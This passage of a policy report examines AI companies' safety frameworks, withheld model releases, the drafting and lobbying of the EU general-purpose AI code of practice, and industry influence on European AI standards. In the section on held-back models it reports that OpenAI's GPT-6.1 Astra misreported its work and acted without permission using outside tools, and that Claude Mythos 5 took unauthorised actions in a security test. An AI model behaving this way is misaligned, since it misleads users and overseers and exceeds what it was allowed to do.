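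Amazon's promise applies only to models that Amazon develops. It does not cover Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon offers to its cloud customers, so Anthropic decides under its own policy whether Claude is safe enough to release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with that policy, which gives Anthropic a check on the companies that host its models. Amazon's framework does not require Amazon to check the developers whose models it hosts, although Amazon could refuse a model that it considers dangerous.

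Nvidia's framework, also from early 2025, grades each model from 1 to 5 according to its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it can act. Higher grades bring closer assessment and more safeguards. Grading by use suits models supplied for particular jobs, such as driving cars or controlling robots, but it suits open-weight models less well because anyone who downloads one can use it in ways Nvidia never assessed. Like the White House commitments, the framework covers Nvidia's models but not its chip sales.

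### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

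Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The conditions in OpenAI's text make the exception narrower than that summary suggests. But OpenAI itself decides whether they are met, and it would be deciding while a rival was taking its customers.

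The same revision dropped persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI now deals with it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected OpenAI's reasoning and pointed out that the original threshold was a serious one, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more positive about the revision, praising its clearer structure and greater attention to misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally. Its main complaint is that the framework generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

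Google DeepMind had already included a similar condition in its February 2025 version, warning that it might not adopt the measures unless other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made the largest change to its framework. In May 2025 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

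The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it commits to itself is clearest for new kinds of biological weapons. It recommends that developers of models with this capability secure their weights roughly to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, which should stop even well-resourced attackers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for the lower threshold, extended to more kinds of use.

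Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent.

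The policy now requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained their risks, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. The policy therefore does not require a delay in a close race where one competitor is careless. Yet Anthropic itself expects a close race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

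Critics can reply that a company which restrains itself only when its rivals do gives those rivals little reason to go first. The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic frameworks all contain such conditions, so all three companies could keep strong safeguards or all three could loosen them, and each could defend either outcome from its own framework. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) wants the government to be able to block training and releases (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland expects many disputed decisions but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

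Anthropic's candour has some merit. The earlier policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without them, and a promise that a company would drop under pressure protects nobody. The new version also adds checks on the company. At least 200 employees must see the complete Risk Report, staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the models were safe enough. A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

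### Who may change the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and the other companies write and amend their own safety frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company can veto a change, but Anthropic must publish the new text and a list of changes by the day they take effect.

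Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed record of changes to its safety policy, including its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The new policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter interval led to rushed work.

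On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard. Anthropic argued that a terrorist was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees would be able to steal it anyway. The argument is plausible, but the timing raises doubt about whether Anthropic relaxed the requirement for that reason or because it would soon have to meet it.

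Between February and July 2026, the policy went through five versions. Some changes gave outsiders more power. In April, for example, the Trust gained the right to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Two other changes redefined the research threshold. Under the July wording, a model does not meet the threshold's second test if AI dramatically speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress constant. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has been hard to define. But the threshold also determines which models count as highly capable, so changing it affects when the company must delay and when it must admit an outside reviewer.

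OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical threshold. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI adopts this as a rule, the safety decision would move from release to training. For now, the company describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

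Some of this text is starting to have legal force, because California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit that law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. Separating the documents lets a company promise more in its voluntary text than it would risk in an enforceable one, but readers have to compare the two to find out what a regulator could enforce.

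### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published grades for the 12 frameworks that companies had released after the Seoul summit. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks and who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so every company could have improved substantially by adopting practices already in use elsewhere. Almost no framework stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or set a capability level at which it would pause development.

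These grades cover only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly, and a careless one could score well with a framework it ignores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, tries to cover conduct as well. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on 35 indicators. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. The index did not grade Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia. Both assessments came before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its 2025 grades are weak evidence about its current policy.

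### Models and training runs that companies held back

The best evidence that internal rules can restrain a company is a decision not to release a model it could have sold. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra model described above, in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

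The new model whose release OpenAI scrapped was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026) that it was worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

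This was a costly decision, and OpenAI's staff based it on tests. It is weaker evidence for the published framework, because the 2025 version tracks three dangers, and neither dishonesty nor acting without permission is among them. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed an internal release standard, which OpenAI can change without telling anyone. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the decision, as well as a safety one, because customers have little use for an agent that misreports its work. A harder test would be a model that customers want and that endangers only other people.

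Anthropic's restraint has been harder to follow from outside. In mid-August 2026 it insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These measures are substantial, but outsiders could not have learned of the pauses from Anthropic's earlier statement.

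On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly announced the company's next delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights before it began. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

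The Responsible Scaling Policy did not obviously require this delay. Amodei does not claim that the model had crossed a threshold or that either of the two situations requiring a pause had arisen. He describes a recent decision to adopt a higher standard. The policy allows this, since Anthropic also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some delay for safety, but weaker evidence about whether the policy could make them do so against their wishes.

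Restraint can also benefit a company. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice when candidates who had turned them down gave this reason. He calls this dynamic a "Race to the Top". It benefits the public if competitors actually copy the practice, and it helps Anthropic hire in the meantime.

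Lifland estimated on 1 December that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group suspects that its model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei also announced an experiment in which the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up while AI increasingly automated its own development, Lifland's group expects the waits to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These waits have a larger effect because they slow every round of improvement, while the pretraining delay happens once.

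The AI Futures Project favours a much longer, internationally agreed slowdown. Its estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they cover only how long dangerous capabilities take to arrive. Amodei's main stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work on that could be worthwhile even if the capabilities came just three days later. Outsiders will have to look for the results of that work in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which must describe the safeguards on each model they cover and any noteworthy changes since the previous report.

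## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Since 2 August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the European Union have had legal duties, and a voluntary code sets out one way to meet them. The code addresses many of the same topics as the companies' own safety frameworks, but independent experts drafted it and a regulator with the power to impose fines backs it.

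### What the AI Act requires and what a signature adds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers must document how they built and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless the models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

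The Act doesn't specify what a good evaluation involves. The code does, as Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) explain in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, written for the European Parliament. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

A company that signs the code and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. It gets less paperwork and more legal certainty than a company that proves compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission also promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties. Signing gives weaker protection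 than following a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code itself. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Companies that made pledges to the White House faced no comparable risk for breaking them.

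### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

In September 2024, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September.

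The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

No company drafted the code, but the AI Office held separate workshops for developers. One took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and more followed. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs list these workshops, along with a survey and the working groups, as a source of feedback for the final text. There is a reasonable case for the workshops, because developers know which tests are feasible and what they cost, and because the Act lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up the code. The Act gives civil society only a supporting role.

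### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the drafting based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It reported that 15 US companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations invited to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office never sent these organisations the minutes, although it had promised to.

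Those other organisations took part through working groups and plenary meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool. Participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings, though they could react with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, said the organisers told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

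Google, by contrast, told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but being muted in a meeting of hundreds is worth much less than a discussion with the people writing the text. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was more generous, telling the investigators that the arrangement could be a compromise in which civil society was included, which the Act did not require, and developers got direct access.

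The investigation also looked at the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. Wavestone, the lead contractor, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought the second contractor, Intellera, in April 2024. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had large technology companies among its paying members. According to insiders, the contractors organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments could affect what the chairs noticed, but the investigation has no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management consulted for the investigation, said such ties to technology companies are not automatically a conflict of interest.

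The Commission had not replied when the investigation was published. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that it later denied giving technology companies more access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend, unless the Commission meant that everyone had some opportunity to comment. In June 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the narrower issue of the consultants. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three AI inquiries that were open in spring 2026, none of which concerned the consultants or the provider workshops.

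Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access towards the end of the drafting.

### Did the text move towards the companies?

The provisions on outside evaluation and on the list of risks allow a rough test, because the companies' requests on both are on record.

| Provision | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
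|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk | Evaluators get time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access on request | Outside assessment before release, unless the model is safe enough to be exempt, and further outside assessment afterwards | Outside evaluation, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer finds no qualified evaluator |
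| Risks that every such developer must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | The same four, plus a compulsory search for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

Microsoft objected twice to the rule on outside evaluation. In February 2025 its *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argued that the promised access went far beyond current practice, in which developers admit selected assessors under strict conditions. In April its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* said outside assessment should be optional. Microsoft pointed out that the Act's preamble allows internal or external testing, that qualified assessors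 are few and that there are no agreed standards for judging them. It proposed that the code only encourage outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and the developer could find a qualified assessor.

Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* likewise opposed compulsory third-party assessments, which it said might expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. A one-page German version for members of the Bundestag, *AI Act Code of Practice*, said the draft required an outside assessment at every step of development.

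The companies lost on the main point, because Appendix 3.5 of the final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes outside evaluation the default, with two exemptions. One covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already gone through the full process, such as a smaller version of it. The other covers a developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluator. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. These exemptions resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions, but they require the developer to justify going without an outside evaluator. Microsoft's remaining condition would have exempted any company with enough expertise of its own, which probably means every leading developer.

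On this provision, the final text most closely matches a proposal from the think tank interface. During the last round of drafting, interface's *Position Statement* recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final text gives a public call lasting 20 working days, or four weeks, as an example of a sufficient search.

The companies had more success with the list of risks. In lobbying papers submitted to member states, Google and Microsoft had both argued for moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional risks. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical wording. The third draft made this change, requiring developers to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

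Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's vice-president for technology that narrowing a law through a code of practice was undemocratic (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Civil society participants also objected, noting in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that an international scientific report on AI safety already treated biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms.

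Both sides of the dispute over whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk could cite the Act. It defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. But the definition also lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk may damage. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that discrimination by advanced models should count because so many applications depend on them, which spreads an old problem on an unprecedented scale.

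Microsoft then asked for harmful manipulation to be removed, arguing that it depends on how a model is deployed and is hard to measure in the model alone, but the chairs kept it. They also strengthened the third draft's treatment of fundamental rights by requiring developers to look for systemic risks to those rights. However, discrimination never returned to the list of named risks, and each developer makes the first judgement about whether its model poses such a risk.

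The wording of the copyright chapter is even closer to a company's request. Google asked in its paper that checks on data be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft, published about three weeks later, replaced a duty to check the copyright status of third-party datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

But lawyers often use that phrase, and the chairs received comments from hundreds of organisations, so almost any edit would have matched somebody's request. The chairs may also have had legal reasons. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) argued that the draft code threatened to undermine the Act, and legal commentators can share a company's reading of the Act without sharing its interests. The US government was also pressing the Commission at the time, according to Euronews (2025). The published papers did not go to the chairs. Microsoft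 sent its two to the German economics ministry, according to the German parliament's lobbying register in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), and Google's went to the finance ministry and the Bundestag, according to the company's own entry in the register. The minutes of the provider workshops, with the chairs' reasons for each change, would be much better evidence.

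Developers also had influence outside the workshops because the code was voluntary and needed their signatures. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory. The chairs therefore had a reason to accommodate the large developers even if they found the developers' arguments weak.

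### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. OpenAI called the code a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports that Google hoped the code would give Europeans access to secure, high-quality tools, but it also complained about departures from copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Microsoft's president had said in July that the company was likely to sign, according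 to CIO Insider's *Microsoft to Sign the EU's Code of Practice to Assist Businesses* (2025).

These companies sell models or cloud services to European businesses, and a bank or hospital will probably prefer a supplier whose legal position is clear. Signing also took relatively little extra work for companies that already had safety frameworks. The safety chapter requires a framework with risk thresholds and safeguards, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been publishing such frameworks for more than a year. But signing also lets a regulator examine practices that the companies could previously drop at will.

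Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, which makes some safeguards difficult to apply and the models difficult to recall. It also earned its money from advertising, so it had less to gain than Microsoft or Amazon from a signature that reassures corporate buyers of AI. These interests don't make Kaplan's legal objection wrong, and Google and Microsoft had raised much the same objection to the drafts.

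xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Its model, Grok, competes with those of companies that had years longer to gather data and sign licences with publishers, so restrictions on data could cost it more. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

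By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Meta was still not on the list, and neither were Nvidia and Apple, which had been listed for the provider workshops.

### Enforcement from August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They let it demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For models on the market before August 2025, the rules become enforceable only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A fine would take time because the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the developer. It need not publicise its early requests for information, so outsiders may learn little about the first months of enforcement.

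The signatories also help apply the code. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to encourage a consistent reading of the text. A study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, published in August 2026, argues that EU policy makes technology companies both subjects of the rules and partners in implementing them, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. The taskforce fits that description, although companies and a regulator also need a place to settle what ambiguous clauses mean.

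The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, but a member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains that she asked the Commission to justify that position. She opened the inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If the Commission is right about its powers, it cannot reject a single lenient clause without rejecting the whole code, and a company could follow the code while doing less than the Act requires.

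## European technical standards and who sits on the committee

Apart from its outright bans, the EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, check the data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make them accurate and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which a private committee writes.

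### From a sentence of law to a standard

The process began in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, when the Commission formally asked two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of AI. It revised the request in 2025 to match the final Act. CEN and CENELEC bring together national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The Commission left out a third European organisation, ETSI, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025).

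CEN and CENELEC develop European AI standards in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts who write the drafts in five working groups, but the experts there speak for themselves and their employers rather than their countries. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its officials attend to explain the law but do not draft or vote. Seven officials were registered as observers at the time. Even so, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) write in *European standardization in flux* that the EU itself admits its part in the discussions is exceptional, especially on fundamental rights.

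A finished draft goes to public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body. Each national body has a "mirror committee" that agrees the country's position, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission then assesses the text against a checklist and, if it passes, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once a standard is cited, a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but with less certainty. For most high-risk systems, the company assesses its own compliance. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

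### What the word "acceptable" leaves open

Article 9 of the Act says that the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but gives no number. Suppose a company tests hiring software on 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and the software wrongly rejects 100 of the men and 130 of the women. One possible standard would compare the errors, and would find that the software wrongly rejects women 30% more often. Another would compare the number accepted, 870 women to 900 men, a ratio of 97%. That would easily satisfy the rule of thumb US regulators use for hiring, which treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination.

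The committee would also have to choose a limit and decide which groups to test and whether the software's benefits can offset the harm. Or it could set no limit and require the company to measure the gap, record why it considers the gap acceptable and repeat the test. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step and still cause the harm.

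A process standard lets the company decide what is acceptable, and the presumption of conformity then protects that decision. This approach has some merit, since the same limit could be too lax for one use and unattainable for another. The Commission's checklist, by contrast, calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements about the product instead of the company's competence.

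The experts could not settle how to handle some of the Act's wording. The original text let companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias where this was "strictly necessary". Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups, writes in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that the committee left this clause alone because it was a permission rather than a duty and there was no earlier work to build on. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks neither the Act nor its standards are likely to answer the hardest legal and political questions. Regulators and courts would then have to answer them case by case, after people have already been refused jobs or loans.

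### Counting the members

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as involved, finding 143 people in total.

| Group | People | Share |
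|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

News coverage, such as *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025), gave a combined figure of 55% for corporations and consultancies. Consultants don't have to name their clients, and some insiders said that large companies pay them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. Other consultants may work for hospitals or public authorities, so counting all consultants as industry is an assumption.

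Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The chip companies Intel and Qualcomm took part, as did Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services. Huawei had four members. US companies supplied 13 to 14 members, which was nearly a quarter of the corporate total and about as many as all of civil society supplied. European companies supplied more than half of the corporate total, but most had only one member each.

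The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the count missed over a quarter of them. Consultants may be overrepresented in the count because they use LinkedIn to find clients and civil servants don't, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who advertises membership.

The Commission has given differing accounts of the committee's balance. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many experts replied or whether consultants counted as independents. If they did, the two counts may be similar, since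 everyone outside the corporations makes up 62% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample.

Headcounts also don't show who does the work. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of it and at most five write the standards. Another expert remembered people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. These are anonymous anecdotes in a campaign group's report, but the second could happen without anyone breaking a rule, because a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch.

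The national committees shape the votes, and some publish their membership lists. In the British committee, two of 89 members came from civil society. In the Dutch one, 30 of 52 came from industry. In the French one, more than half came from industry and 4% from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, so most of the influence comes earlier, while the committee is still debating that position.

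### What a seat costs

A company that wants a seat pays a membership fee to its national standards body and covers its expert's salary, travel and hotels. For smaller groups, time is at least as big an obstacle as money. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described attending the meetings and consolidating everyone's feedback as a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

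EU law gives four organisations a right to take part, though not to vote, and the EU helps to fund them. On average, the consumer group ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, received €1.65 million. This money, about €4.2 million, covers standards of every kind, from toys to machinery. If one full-time expert costs €120,000 a year including travel, an organisation that wanted one in each of JTC 21's five working groups would need €600,000 a year, which is more than ETUC's whole grant but trivial for Microsoft.

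The Commission says EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but accepts that long procedures and the remaining expense still limit their participation. The grants have given them real influence. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for some of the most important standards, those on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a smaller task group on inclusiveness.

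### The standards bodies' defence

In their own reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC point to the public enquiry, the formal vote by national members and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The Commission adds that the work needs industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

The national vote limits what any one company can do, but it guards better against domination by a single country than by a company with offices in twenty countries. Consensus has a similar weakness because in standards work it means the absence of sustained opposition, so an organisation that can't afford to send anyone to a meeting is in effect counted as agreeing.

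Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to have experts' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes made public. The Commission answered that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut AI companies out of JTC 21, and that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need study. The first objection does not address most of the request, since publishing the name of an expert's employer would not exclude anyone.

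Mueller (2025) accepts that industry can capture standards but argues that careful institutional design and government support can manage the problem. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and Shaw propose a bigger change, in which the Commission itself would preside over politically contested digital standards as "common specifications". The AI Act allows this, though the Commission said in February that it had no plans to do it. The change would put a public body in charge of the text, but lobbying would continue, as it did during the drafting of the code of practice.

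### ISO/IEC 42001 and the American approach

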